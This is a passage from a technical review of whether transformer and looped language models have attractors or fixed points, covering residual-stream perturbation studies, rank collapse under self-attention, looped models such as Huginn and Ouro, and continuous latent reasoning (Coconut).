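The averaging rules also affect what information survives. One rule that Lys and colleagues tried mixes a fixed share of the state from the ordinary pass into every new state. This is a form of input re-injection, so information about the text can stay in the loop.

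Chen and colleagues report stable scores for K up to 24. Each pass applies only 1/K of the update and the loop stops after K passes, so it covers about the same total distance however large K is. We can therefore infer little from the stable scores about whether the loop has settled or what would happen if it continued.

They conclude that the block is not a contraction, partly because methods designed to reach a fixed point faster scored very poorly. Anderson acceleration, which extrapolates from several earlier states, lost about 18 points at K = 8. The conclusion is plausible, but benchmark scores cannot establish it, because reaching a fixed point quickly would also lower the scores if the later layers could not use that fixed point. Measuring the relative residual and displacing the state would test the claim directly.

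### Why a single pass is not a loop

Researchers also describe ordinary, unlooped models as having attractors. In an ordinary pass, each layer has its own weights, so the state follows

h(l+1) = F_l(h(l))

with a different map F_l at every layer l. A vector that layer 12 returns unchanged may move at layer 13, so a fixed point of one layer has no special status in the pass as a whole. There is no long run either, because the pass ends after the last layer.

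The idea still makes sense under a different definition. The course of the residual stream over a range of layers is attracting if states displaced from it are closer to it at the end of the range than at the start. For example, suppose three layers replace the state h with h/2 + 1, then h/2 + 4, then h/2 − 3. A run that starts at 8 goes to 5, 6.5 and 0.25, and a run that starts at 0 goes to 1, 4.5 and −0.75. Neither run settles, but the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. Unlike an attractor, an attracting course doesn't indicate where the stream would end up if the process continued.

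Real layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so a layer can shrink a displacement only by adding a vector that points partly against it. If what the layer adds doesn't depend on the displacement, the displacement stays the same absolute size.

### Moving the stream to another place

Fernando and Guitchounts looked for such a return in Llama 3.1 8B by "teleporting" the residual stream. They collected vectors from many texts at 64 points in the model, two per layer, and found the two directions in which the vectors varied most. They then laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane defined by these directions. For each grid point, they built a full vector of 4,096 numbers, replaced the original vector with it at a chosen layer, and recorded where the stream went next.

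The paper is inconsistent about where the stream recovers best. Its results show better recovery at the middle layers (7, 15 and 23) than at the first and last, but its discussion places the most robust self-correction in the lower layers. The plotted arrows cover only the next 12 measuring points, or six layers, so they show the direction in which the stream first moved but not whether it recovered.

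The way the vectors were built also makes the layers harder to compare. Each new vector is the average over all texts and all layers plus a combination of the two chosen directions, so it lacks the original's components in the other 4,094 directions. Because activations grow with depth, that average is probably much longer than a normal vector at layer 0. Later layers would then have to add unusually large vectors to bring the stream back, which may be why displacements at layer 0 ended so far off.

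Earlier token positions could also cause a displaced vector to return. The analysis follows the last token of the prompt, and if the earlier positions keep their original vectors, attention can copy information about the prompt from them back into the last position. The stream would then recover because it received its input again, much as a loop with re-injection does.

### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured how the output responds as the stream moves gradually from one text's vector to another's. They took the vectors A and B of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token. They then ran the rest of the model on the first prompt with

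A + α(B − A)

in place of A, for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. At each value they measured how far the last layer's vector had moved from its undisturbed position, as a share of the total distance at α = 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". Qwen2-0.5B continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". For dissimilar pairs like this, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle and then barely changed again. For similar pairs, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, within which the output hardly responds to small changes, and that similar prompts lie in the same region.

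They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. In untrained models, the output changed almost linearly. Replacing the vector after layer 7 instead of layer 1 made the curve smoother, but it still had a jump. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

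The flat stretches satisfy part of the definition of an attracting course, because a displacement that stays within a region makes little difference at the end. They do not show that the model has attractors in the sense of a loop, because a function applied only once can produce the same shape. For example, tanh(10x) is almost flat at −1, rises steeply around zero and is almost flat again at 1. When its output is repeatedly fed back in, it settles near −1 or 1. The function −tanh(10x) is flat in the same places, but its loop keeps alternating between values near −1 and 1. The regions show which inputs lead to similar outputs, but the behaviour of a loop also depends on where those outputs fall when they are fed back in.

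### Concept attractors

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) make the most explicit claim that a single pass has attractors. They gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds: Harry Potter, *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia and *Star Wars*. At layer 24 the vectors formed four clusters, although the prompts shared few words. Programming languages separated best at layer 19, natural languages at layer 27 and literature at layer 18.

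They explain the clusters with iterated function systems, which are sets of contractions applied repeatedly. Such a system draws every starting state toward one set of points, called its attractor. But they compute a concept's attractor by averaging the vectors of its prompts, at the layer where the concepts are furthest apart relative to the spread within each. Any group of vectors has an average, so this calculation doesn't test whether states move toward it.

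To connect the averages to the theory, the researchers look for a single map V → MV + t that, applied some number of times, carries a concept's vectors from layer 0 to their places in the cluster. They restrict M to contractions. A good fit is weak evidence, because any tight cluster has a map of this kind that fits it well. Setting M to zero and t to the cluster's average gives a contraction that sends every prompt's vector to the average in one step. They also fit a separate map for each concept, whereas the model runs every prompt through the same layers.

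The clusters are real, but the end states may be similar only because the inputs are. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and a question about Mount Doom share few words but concern the same book, and a model that has learned this will represent them in similar ways. If a cluster were an attractor, states pushed away from it would return. An invariant set would also stay in place when the map is applied again, but here the clusters separate best at a particular layer, which depends on the kind of concept.

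The averages have practical uses. When the average for Harry Potter is converted into token scores, words such as "wizard" and "Hogwarts" score highly, as does the pound sign. Subtracting an average computed from toxic sentences at layer 16 reduced the toxicity score of text rewritten by Llama 2 7B from 71.60 to 37.66, but the text's overlap with reference versions also fell, from 73.15 to 61.27. These results show that the averages carry information that affects later layers. The results would be equally possible if the averages were just directions associated with a topic, which is how most work on steering models by adding vectors treats them.

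A stricter test would be to displace a prompt's vector several layers before the cluster forms and measure its absolute distance to the undisturbed vector at each later layer. A shrinking distance would still need careful interpretation, because attention mixes vectors across positions and can make a text's tokens more alike regardless of its subject.

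## Why repeated self-attention makes tokens alike

Each round of attention tends to make the vectors at different token positions more alike. If attention runs often enough, the differences between tokens can fade, along with any information they carried. Mathematicians have proved this for simplified transformers, including some untrained ones, so the proofs help to separate which effects of a loop come from a model's training and which attention's averaging would produce anyway.

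### Attention as weighted averaging

At each position, attention compares the local vector with the vectors it may read and turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1. It then outputs a weighted average:

output_i = Σ_j A_ij V h_j

Here A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and V is the value matrix, which transforms each vector before averaging. A real layer has several such units, called heads, and combines their results.

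Take two tokens a and b, and let V leave vectors unchanged. If each token gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3, then

a ← 0.7a + 0.3b and b ← 0.3a + 0.7b

The mean stays the same, but each layer cuts the difference to 0.4 of its previous size, so about 0.01 of it is left after five layers. Tokens that start at 10 and 0 reach 5.05 and 4.95. Two pairs with different means never converge to the same values, so this isn't a contraction in the strict sense.

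A residual connection, also called a skip connection, adds the average to the old vector. The mean then doubles at each layer and the difference grows by a factor of 1.4. If the model rescales the vectors to a fixed length, only the ratio of difference to mean matters, and each layer multiplies that ratio by 0.7. About 17% of the original ratio is left after five layers, so the residual connection slows the loss here but doesn't stop it.

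In pre-norm models, the residual stream keeps growing. Suppose the two tokens start with length 1 and point in nearly the same direction. Each layer adds about 1 to their length, so each layer turns them less than the one before. The ratio is multiplied by 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.85 and so on, which leaves 0.38 of its starting value after five layers. Reaching 0.01 takes about 2,600 layers, compared with 13 at a constant factor of 0.7. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) also finds that common normalization schemes change the speed of contraction.

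Averaging can also look like a return to an attractor. If we displace a by 1 in the first version of the example and leave b unchanged, the displacement at a shrinks to 0.505 after five layers, but b picks up the other 0.495. An experimenter who measures only a will see the disturbance shrink, although the total across both tokens is still 1.

### How fast attention collapses on its own

In a real transformer, the attention weights depend on the tokens. The factor of 0.4 in the example is the weight that a gives to itself minus the weight that b gives to a. As the tokens become alike, so do these two weights. Once the weights are equal, both tokens receive the same average and the difference between them vanishes in a single layer.

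Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, turned this into a bound. They write the tokens as the rows of a matrix and measure the spread r, which is the size of what remains after subtracting the one vector that best fits all the rows. For a layer with a single attention head and nothing else,

r(next) ≤ c r³

where c grows with the size of the weight matrices. With c = 1 and a spread of 0.1, the bound falls to 0.001, then 10^-9, then 10^-27. The researchers call this doubly exponential convergence. In the limit all rows are identical, which gives a matrix of rank one, so the effect is known as rank collapse.

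The bound guarantees collapse only if the spread starts small enough. With c = 1 and a spread of 2, the bound is 8, so it doesn't show that the spread will shrink. But in experiments, collapse was more widespread than the bound guarantees. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the tokens quickly became alike both before and after training.

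They also trained a one-layer transformer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, then fed its predictions back as input. Although the network had learned each single step almost perfectly, with attention alone and 32 hidden dimensions the two points drifted together instead of following the arcs. With 128 dimensions the drift was hardly visible, and adding a skip connection or a feed-forward network stopped or greatly slowed it.

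### Tokens moving on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, study what happens over unlimited depth. They treat depth as continuous time t and each token as a point x_i on a sphere of radius 1, which stands in for the rescaling of vectors. The equation of motion is

dx_i/dt = P_i(Σ_j A_ij V x_j), with A_ij proportional to exp(β⟨Qx_i, Kx_j⟩)

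P_i removes the part of the movement that points along x_i, so the token stays on the sphere. The matrices Q and K transform the vectors before attention compares them, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, which equals cosine similarity for vectors of length 1. The parameter β controls how much more weight attention gives to better matches, and at β = 0 every token gets the same weight.

The model has one head and no feed-forward networks, and every token can attend to every other. Most of the theorems also set Q, K and V to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Each token then moves toward a weighted average of all tokens, with more weight on those similar to it. In three or more dimensions, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, whatever the value of β. The paper credits this result to earlier work and adds that if all tokens start in the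 same open hemisphere, their distance to the common point shrinks exponentially. Randomly placed tokens almost surely start in the same open hemisphere when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.

The argument uses an energy function, as Hopfield networks do. The energy is proportional to the sum of exp(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) over all pairs of tokens. It rises as the tokens move and is highest when they all coincide. Tokens can stay still in other arrangements, such as two tokens at exactly opposite points, but these arrangements are unstable and tokens reach them only from exceptional starting positions.

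For two tokens that start at right angles, with β = 0, the equation gives a cosine similarity of tanh(t), which is 0.76 at t = 1 and 0.96 at t = 2. The point where the tokens meet on the sphere depends on where they started, so the attractor is the whole set of states in which all tokens coincide. The direction they share can therefore still carry information about the text.

### Groups that last a long time

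A large β greatly slows the merging. For the same two tokens, the similarity initially rises at about 0.00025 per unit of time when β = 9, compared with 1 when β = 0. Tokens that are already close still attract each other strongly, so they quickly form groups, which then take a long time to merge.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove this for n tokens that start in tight, well-separated groups. Each group shrinks almost to a point, and the groups stay apart for a time of at least

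(ε/n) × e^((1 − α)β)

where ε measures the width of the groups and α is the highest cosine similarity between tokens in different groups. If the groups are at right angles (α = 0), raising β from 4 to 9 multiplies this time by about 150. In a simulation of five tokens on a circle with β = 4, two groups had formed by about t = 9 and lasted until about t = 356.

If one layer corresponds to one unit of time, a model with a few dozen layers would stop long before such groups merged, so the final single cluster is a poor guide to an ordinary pass. A long loop could reach that cluster, but an experimenter who stopped this simulation at t = 100 would report two stable groups, even though they eventually merge.

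Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, let β grow with the number of tokens. They show that the tokens first collapse onto a low-dimensional subspace, then form clusters, which finally merge one after another. *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) derives convergence speeds for large β. Its model still has a single attention head and no feed-forward networks, so it is not much closer to a real transformer.

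### What causal masking changes

Most language models that generate text use causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With this mask, a stays the same in the averaging example and b becomes 0.3a + 0.7b. The difference between them is multiplied by 0.7 at each layer, so b converges to a instead of both tokens converging to their mean.

*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proves that tokens on the sphere also end in a single cluster under causal masking, for any Q and K, when V is the identity. The first token attends only to itself, so it never moves, and the cluster forms at its position on the sphere. Many language models place the same marker before every text. In this idealised model, every text would then end in the same state, with none of its content retained.

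Other masks slow the collapse. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou et al., 2024) proves that, without rescaling and with bounded weights, tokens converge exponentially under any mask in which at least one token can influence all the others, directly or through intermediaries. If tokens can read only their neighbours, the influence takes more layers to spread and the guaranteed rate of convergence is slower.

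### Value matrices, feed-forward networks and skip connections

Dong and colleagues argued that rescaling the vectors cannot prevent rank collapse. Wu and colleagues disproved this with two tokens in two dimensions, using causal masking and a value matrix V other than the identity. In one version of their example, V turns (x, y) into (x, y + 2x). The first token has settled at (0, 1), and the second is at (−0.5, −0.866) and gives both tokens equal weight. Averaging moves the second token to (−0.25, 0.067), and V then moves it to (−0.25, −0.433). This is exactly half its old vector, so V has cancelled the first token's pull on its direction, and rescaling returns it to where it was. Without rescaling, the second token's vector would stay shorter, and V would shift it too little to cancel the same pull at the next layer.

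This fixed point attracts a range of starting positions, so two tokens can remain clearly different after any number of layers. But the researchers prove that tokens still collapse for broad classes of inputs when the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors.

*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) gives a partial proof that causal attention can gather tokens into two clusters, at opposite points that depend on the value matrix. The proof analyses the last token and assumes that all earlier ones have already reached one of these points. If tokens did cluster this way, the points would reflect the weights and not the text, and each token would keep only a single bit recording which point it reached, much like the sign in the −2 tanh(h) loop.

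Feed-forward networks can widen small differences between tokens. A network that tripled every difference would more than offset the factor of 0.4 in the averaging example. Dong and colleagues' bound weakens as the feed-forward networks stretch differences more. But these networks cannot restore a difference that has vanished completely, because identical inputs produce identical outputs.

With skip connections, the output of an attention-only network is a sum over many routes, each passing through some layers and skipping others. One route skips every layer and carries the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues use this to prove that infinitely many weight settings avoid any loss of spread among the tokens. In their simplest case, every value matrix is zero, so attention does nothing. The proof does not show that trained weights also avoid this loss.

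### What happens in trained models

ALBERT is a useful test because all its layers share the same weights, so an ordinary forward pass already applies the same layer repeatedly. In the paper that introduced the sphere model, Geshkovski and colleagues ran ALBERT XLarge v2 on one random Wikipedia paragraph and plotted the inner products of all pairs of tokens at successive layers. More and more pairs had values near 1 up to the 24th and last layer. When they extended the model to 48 layers, the clustering became stronger.

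This agrees with the theory, but the result comes from one text, and the paper shows it in histograms without a summary statistic. ALBERT also has feed-forward networks and several attention heads, which the theorems leave out, so the histograms do not show that attention caused the clustering.

Wu and colleagues measured this more broadly, using 3,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. In all four models the tokens became more similar with depth, measured by absolute cosine similarity. But the token matrix kept its full rank. Its smallest singular value, which would be zero if any token were a linear combination of the others, stayed well above zero.

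Both findings can hold at once. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they still differ in their second entries, and a later layer could amplify that difference. Rising similarity is therefore weak evidence that content has disappeared. Full rank is also weak evidence that content remains usable, because the tokens in the averaging example keep full rank at every finite layer while their difference shrinks toward zero. Trying to recover each token's identity from its vector after every pass would be a direct test.

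Ordinary language models do not meet the theorems' assumptions, because they have different weights at each layer, many heads, feed-forward networks, learned value matrices and usually pre-norm rescaling. The theorems therefore do not prove that repeating a block of middle layers would make all tokens identical, or that tokens becoming alike is why naive looping lowers benchmark scores.

They are more useful as a baseline. Tokens form groups even when Q, K and V are identity matrices, which contain nothing learned, so groups of similar tokens within one text are not by themselves evidence that a model has learned concepts. This baseline does not explain the clusters that Chytas and Singh found, because they compared vectors from different prompts. Averaging within each prompt makes its own tokens more alike, but it should not make vectors from two prompts alike unless the prompts share something,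 such as their subject or first token.

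## Models trained to loop their own layers

An ordinary model's middle layers never receive their own output during training, so looping them can produce states that the later layers cannot use. A looped model is trained with one block of layers applied several times, so its weights can adapt to the repetition. Most looped models that researchers have examined approach a fixed point as the block keeps running, but Ouro-1.4B, one of the best known, does not. A settled state doesn't show that the model has finished reasoning, because some models' predictions get worse as their states settle, and others answer well without settling.

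### Prompt-once and re-reading loops

A looped model can have three parts. The first layers, called the prelude, run once and turn the text into vectors. A middle block then runs several times, and the last layers, called the coda, run once and prepare the prediction. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, has two prelude layers, four looped layers and two coda layers. It was trained with a random number of passes, with a mean of 32. ByteDance's Ouro has no prelude or coda. Its 1.4-billion-parameter version loops all 24 layers and was trained with exactly four passes.

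The two models also differ in how the prompt x enters the loop. Ouro is a prompt-once loop:

h(0) = E(x), h(t+1) = f(h(t))

E looks up the vector for each token and f is the looped block. After the start, the prompt exists only in the state. Huginn is a re-reading loop:

e = P(x), h(0) = random noise, h(t+1) = f(W[e, h(t)])

P is the prelude. At every pass, the model concatenates e and the current state, and a learned matrix W projects the result back to the usual width. This input re-injection lets the final state differ between prompts even if no trace of h(0) survives.

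If a loop receives the prompt only at the start, its later states must preserve information about the starting state. A contraction loses this information as it settles, because it converges to the same end state from every start. The loop must therefore have many possible end states or stop before it settles.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models of both kinds, re-reading and prompt-once, after adding random noise to the loop's starting state. Re-reading models produced garbled text and refusals about as often as without noise, even when the noise was fifty times as long as the starting vector. Every prompt-once model collapsed when the noise was four times as long as that vector. Some of their answers were broken text, and others were fluent but about something the prompt didn't mention.

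The result follows from the two designs, so it doesn't show that re-reading models resist disturbance in general. The noise damaged the only copy of the prompt in a prompt-once loop, while in a re-reading loop it replaced one random start with another and left e untouched. The start still made some difference in the re-reading models. At the highest noise level, their answers scored only 0.39 to 0.77 for similarity to the noise-free ones, where 1 means identical. A very small difference between end states could explain this, because one changed token can change the rest of the text.

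Re-injection can also help a model that loops all its layers. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to a billion parameters. They found that fully looped models predicted text better when each pass received the token's original vector again, rescaled separately from the state.

### Where the states go

A looped block can reach a fixed point while its layers keep changing the vector within each pass. Suppose a block has two layers, the first replacing h with 0.5h + 3 and the second subtracting 2. Together they give 0.5h + 1, which settles at 2 when repeated. On every pass after that, the first layer changes 2 to 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4, and the second changes it back to 2. Each layer's output therefore has its own fixed point, 4 after the first layer and 2 after the second. These would be equal only if neither layer changed the settled value.

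*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* looked for this pattern in trained models. The researchers ran each model for 128 passes on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and measured how far the state after each layer was from its position on the final pass. In Huginn, and in a small Llama model that other researchers had converted to looping, the distance fell quickly at every layer. A two-dimensional plot shows the Llama model's state repeating the same closed path through the block. In Ouro-1.4B, the state changed little from one pass to the next but did not reach a fixed point.

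Geiping and colleagues had noticed a few tokens in Huginn whose state does not settle but either circles ("orbits") or drifts steadily in one direction ("sliders"). The later analysis found that only about 0.02 per cent of tokens across the GSM8K test set failed to settle. A long system prompt describing Huginn's character raised the share to 0.14 per cent, while padding of the same length raised it to 0.05 per cent, so the prompt's content seems to matter as well as its length. These shares are probably too low, because the count treated a token as settled if its cosine similarity to the final state was at least 0.95 on nine tenths of the passes, and a cycle that swings through less than 18 degrees can meet that condition. The researchers also chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact figures depend on them.

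Looped models with random, untrained weights show similar cyclic behaviour, so a closed path through the block does not by itself show that the model has learned to reason in steps.

### Does Ouro settle?

Ouro's attention weights hardly change after the first pass, but this doesn't show that its state settles. The mechanistic analysis proves that attention weights must stop changing when the state does, if the inputs to attention stay bounded. The weights can also stop changing while the state keeps moving in directions that don't affect the comparisons between tokens.

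Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six passes and counted a token as settled if its late steps were less than a quarter as long as its early ones. By this measure, 93 to 96 per cent of tokens settled in Ouro-2.6B, but only 10 to 19 per cent in Ouro-1.4B. The larger model began as a copy of the smaller one with its layers repeated, which gave its block 48 layers, and was then trained further.

Six passes contain only five steps, and the test compares the fifth with the first. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 would pass. But a state that kept moving in one direction with steps shrinking in this pattern would never converge, because the sum of the steps grows without limit. The test can also fail a loop that does converge. If a contraction shortens each step to 0.8 times the previous one, the fifth step is still 0.41 times as long as the first, so the token counts as unsettled.

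The number of passes also affects the result. If a loop's steps shrink at a constant rate, each must be less than about 0.71 times as long as the previous one for the loop to count as settled after six passes. Huginn ran for 16 passes, and the test compared its last five steps with its first five, so a factor of 0.87 was enough. In Ouro-1.4B the fifth step was about half as long as the first, a factor of roughly 0.84 per step. At that rate, the model would have met the 16-pass threshold and eventually converged. The 128-pass measurement shows that it did not, so six passes are a poor basis for predicting where a loop ends.

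*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states that Huginn's states approach fixed points and Ouro's do not. All three papers agree about Ouro-1.4B. They appear to conflict only over Ouro-2.6B, whose state clearly slows down over six passes. A state can slow down whether or not it is approaching a fixed point, so only a much longer run with a perturbation test could establish whether the larger model has attractors.

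### What training for fixed points changes

Huang and colleagues test for fixed points using the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each pass, so the third pass on a new token uses the set stored during the third pass on earlier tokens. If the earlier tokens' activations have settled, the sets from later passes are almost identical, and keeping only the last one should do little harm.

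A model of Huginn's type with 1.6 billion parameters, always trained with five passes, solved 50.6 per cent of GSM8K problems with all sets available and 21.2 per cent when every pass had to read the last set. A model of the same size trained with a random number of passes, five on average, solved 47.6 per cent with only the last set. Another version, which adjusted the distribution of passes during training, solved 47.9 per cent.

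The fall from 50.6 to 21.2 shows that the early passes of the fixed-depth model stored information that later tokens needed and could not get from the final states. It isn't evidence of poor reasoning, because without sharing the model did at least as well on GSM8K as the models trained to tolerate sharing. Training at a single depth seems to produce a sequence of five different steps, each of which relies on the matching step for earlier tokens.

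How far back training traces the error through the loop also matters. Normally, it traces the error through every pass. When a model trained this way with five passes was run for 64, its perplexity rose by more than 25 per cent, and keeping only the last stored set raised it by 21 per cent. When training traced the error through only the last two passes, the increases were at most 2 and 3 per cent respectively. This is plausibly because training then doesn't reward an early pass for preparing something that only a much later pass will use.

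The state can cancel part of the re-injected input. In Parcae, the block receives a shrunken copy of the state plus an input vector q. If q is (2, 0) and the shrunken state is (−1.5, 1), their sum is (0.5, 1), so the state has cancelled three quarters of the input. Huang and colleagues first remove the part of the state that lies along q, which leaves (0, 1), and then add q to get (2, 1). At three model sizes, this lowered perplexity by 0.3 to 1.4 per cent compared with Parcae's rule.

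In the cleanest test of stability, from the mechanistic analysis, researchers trained small Parcae-style models that differed only in ρ, a number that multiplies the state between passes. Training used eight passes on average and never more than 16. With ρ at 1, the state kept growing in longer runs, and perplexity rose once the number of passes exceeded the training range. With ρ at 0.25, both stayed steady for up to 128 passes. Stability therefore protected the model from harm, but more than a hundred extra passes brought no improvement.

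Yang and colleagues add stability to the training objective with STARS, a method that penalises a large spectral radius of the loop's Jacobian and varies the number of passes. On GSM8K, Ouro-1.4B's score fell 20.47 per cent from its peak after eight passes. With STARS, it fell 8.26 per cent from a peak that was 4.01 per cent higher.

### Attractor Models

*Solve the Loop* goes further and makes the fixed point itself the model's output. In its Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer B, the backbone, proposes an output vector for each token. A second and usually smaller network A then refines the proposal:

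y(0) = B(x), y(t+1) = A(y(t), y(0))

The loop starts from the proposal and receives it again as input at each pass. Without this repeated input, the loop could end in the same state for every proposal. The program stops the loop when the relative residual falls below a set tolerance or the number of steps reaches a limit, then converts the final vector into token probabilities.

To reach the fixed point faster, the model uses Anderson acceleration, the extrapolation method that badly damaged Qwen3-1.7B-Base when Chen and colleagues applied it to a frozen block. Here the training objective scores the prediction made from the approximate fixed point, so reaching that point quickly is useful. Despite the name, the method does not guarantee an attractor. A solver can find a state that A returns unchanged but that plain repetition, starting from nearby, would move away from, such as zero in the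 loop −2 tanh(h).

As training progressed, the backbone's proposals moved closer to the fixed point, and the solver needed fewer steps. The researchers call this equilibrium internalization and report that they could remove the solver after training with little loss. The objective doesn't directly reward this, because once the loop reaches an exact fixed point, its starting state no longer matters. In the loop 0.5h + x, which settles at 2x, this corresponds to the backbone learning to supply 2x as the starting state.

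The number of passes a loop takes to settle is hard to interpret. A loop may settle after one pass because the problem was easy or because the backbone solved it before the loop began.

### Whether a settled state is a finished answer

If settling meant that reasoning was complete, predictions should improve as the state settles and then stay at their best. Olszowiec and colleagues measured the share of tokens that settled and how well each pass predicted the next token of the prompt, as shown in the table.

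| Model | Prompt enters | Passes in training | Passes in test | Tokens settled | Prediction over the passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Once | 4 | 6 | 10–19% | Best at pass 3 or 4, then worse |
| Ouro-2.6B | Once | 4 | 6 | 93–96% | Best at pass 4, then worse |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Once | 4 | 6 | 86–92% | Mostly best at pass 1 or 2, then worse |
| LoopUS-1.7B | Once | Up to 20 | 20 | 100% | Large gain at pass 2, then flat |
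| Parcae-1.3B | Every pass | Mean 8 | 8 | 100% | Small early gain, then flat |
| Huginn | Every pass | Mean 32 | 16 | 98–99% | Rises until about pass 8–10, then flat |

Huginn best fits the hope that a model's predictions improve as its states settle. Its accuracy rose from 0.454 to 0.620 and did not fall afterwards. The two Ouro-2.6B models are the clearest exceptions, because their states changed more slowly while their predictions got worse. In the Thinking version, which had extra training on reasoning, the loop turned 6.3 per cent of the predictions from right to wrong and 3.9 per cent from wrong to right.

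Confidence can also rise without a matching rise in accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It grew from 0.13–0.14 on the first pass to 0.18–0.21 on the last in the two Thinking models, but hardly changed in Parcae.

A weakness of these comparisons is that the researchers measured settling while the models generated answers, but measured accuracy at predicting the next word of the questions, which is not the same as solving them. The Thinking models' extra training may simply have made them worse at predicting questions. Ouro-1.4B's decline on GSM8K is more direct evidence that additional passes can spoil answers, although that model does not settle.

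Yang and colleagues found stable states that gave wrong answers. They trained models with a single looped layer to add two four-digit numbers in four passes. In some versions, the model rescaled the whole residual stream after each update, which kept the state bounded. When these models ran for longer, their states moved toward attractors but their accuracy fell. Adding a final layer outside the loop drew the end states closer together without improving the answers. A state that gives a wrong answer could therefore pass every test for an attractor, because residual and perturbation tests check only whether the state stays where it is.

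A prediction can also stop changing long before the state does. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the pass after which a token's most probable prediction never changed again. In six of the eight models, this was the first pass for 76 to 89 per cent of generated tokens. In Huginn, the prediction was final after one pass for 33 per cent of tokens, and reaching 90 per cent took 8 to 11 passes. Much of the later movement in the state therefore leaves the output word unchanged. This does not mean that the model has found the solution early, because many tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict from the preceding words.

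Difficulty barely affected settling on MATH, a collection of competition problems, though harder problems should take longer to settle if the loop worked until a problem was solved. From the easiest to the hardest level, the share of settled tokens changed by less than three percentage points, and the number of times the top prediction changed stayed almost the same. Huginn was a partial exception on plain arithmetic, where its top prediction changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

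### Reading the intermediate states as words

A more direct way to look for reasoning is to turn the states into words before the loop ends. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final rescaling and output table to an intermediate vector. Lu and colleagues (2025) tried it on Huginn, along with a version that first runs the vector through the coda. According to Olszowiec and colleagues' summary, the words depended on which layer of the block the vector came from, switched back and forth, and formed no clear chain of thought.

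Per-layer fixed points could explain why the decoded words go back and forth. If the state follows a closed path through four layers, the logit lens will give different words at different layers and repeat them on the next pass. The words can keep changing this way after the state has settled, so the changes are not evidence that the model is still reasoning.

The mechanistic analysis avoided this problem by comparing the same layer across passes on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In later passes through Ouro, the logit lens was worse at identifying correct answers in the early layers than at the end of the previous pass, then improved again toward the end of the block. The early layers apparently move the vectors out of the form the output table can use, and the later layers move them back.

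Unreadable states can still hold useful information. The same researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's vectors to pick the right answer. In Huginn, the classifier's accuracy rose strongly over about the first ten passes and then levelled off. So the early passes improve information relevant to the answer, even though the logit lens shows no steps in words. However, the classifier learned from labelled answers, so its success does not show that Huginn uses the same information for its own predictions.

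## Hidden states carried into the next step

The looped models above run their layers several times at one token position, then start again at the next. Other loops pass a vector from one generation step to the next. A model that wasn't trained with this feedback tends to repeat itself when it receives such a vector, and training with the feedback reduces the repetition in some designs but not in others. The best evidence for an attractor comes from language models that generate text by removing noise, though only in a simplified version of the loop.

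### Coconut

Ordinary generation reduces the final hidden state to a single token. If a model gives "left" a probability of 0.55 and "right" 0.45 and picks "left", the next input contains only "left". Later positions can still read what attention stored at earlier layers, but not the final vector. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that written reasoning goes through this reduction at every step, discarding any sign that several continuations were plausible.

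Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, leaves the reduction out. As *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) explains, the model switches into a latent mode after the question, in which its last hidden state replaces the next token's input vector. If e(x) is the vector for token x and the switch comes after token i, the input sequence is

e(x_1), …, e(x_i), h_i, h_(i+1), …

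until the model returns to writing tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) notes that each vector becomes a new element of the sequence, which later steps can attend to. Attention also keeps the question available throughout, much as input re-injection does.

The model has to learn to use these vectors. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes the training, which starts from questions with written reasoning divided into chunks. At stage m, m hidden states replace the first m chunks, and the training loss covers only the remaining text. Because the model does not choose a token between one hidden state and the next, the error signal can pass back through the states and train earlier steps to produce vectors that later steps can use.

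A vector that could encode several possible next steps doesn't necessarily do so. One way to test whether the model relies on the vectors is to alter them and see whether the answer changes. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) perturbs Coconut's vectors in one condition and written reasoning steps in the other.

### Why hidden states make poor inputs

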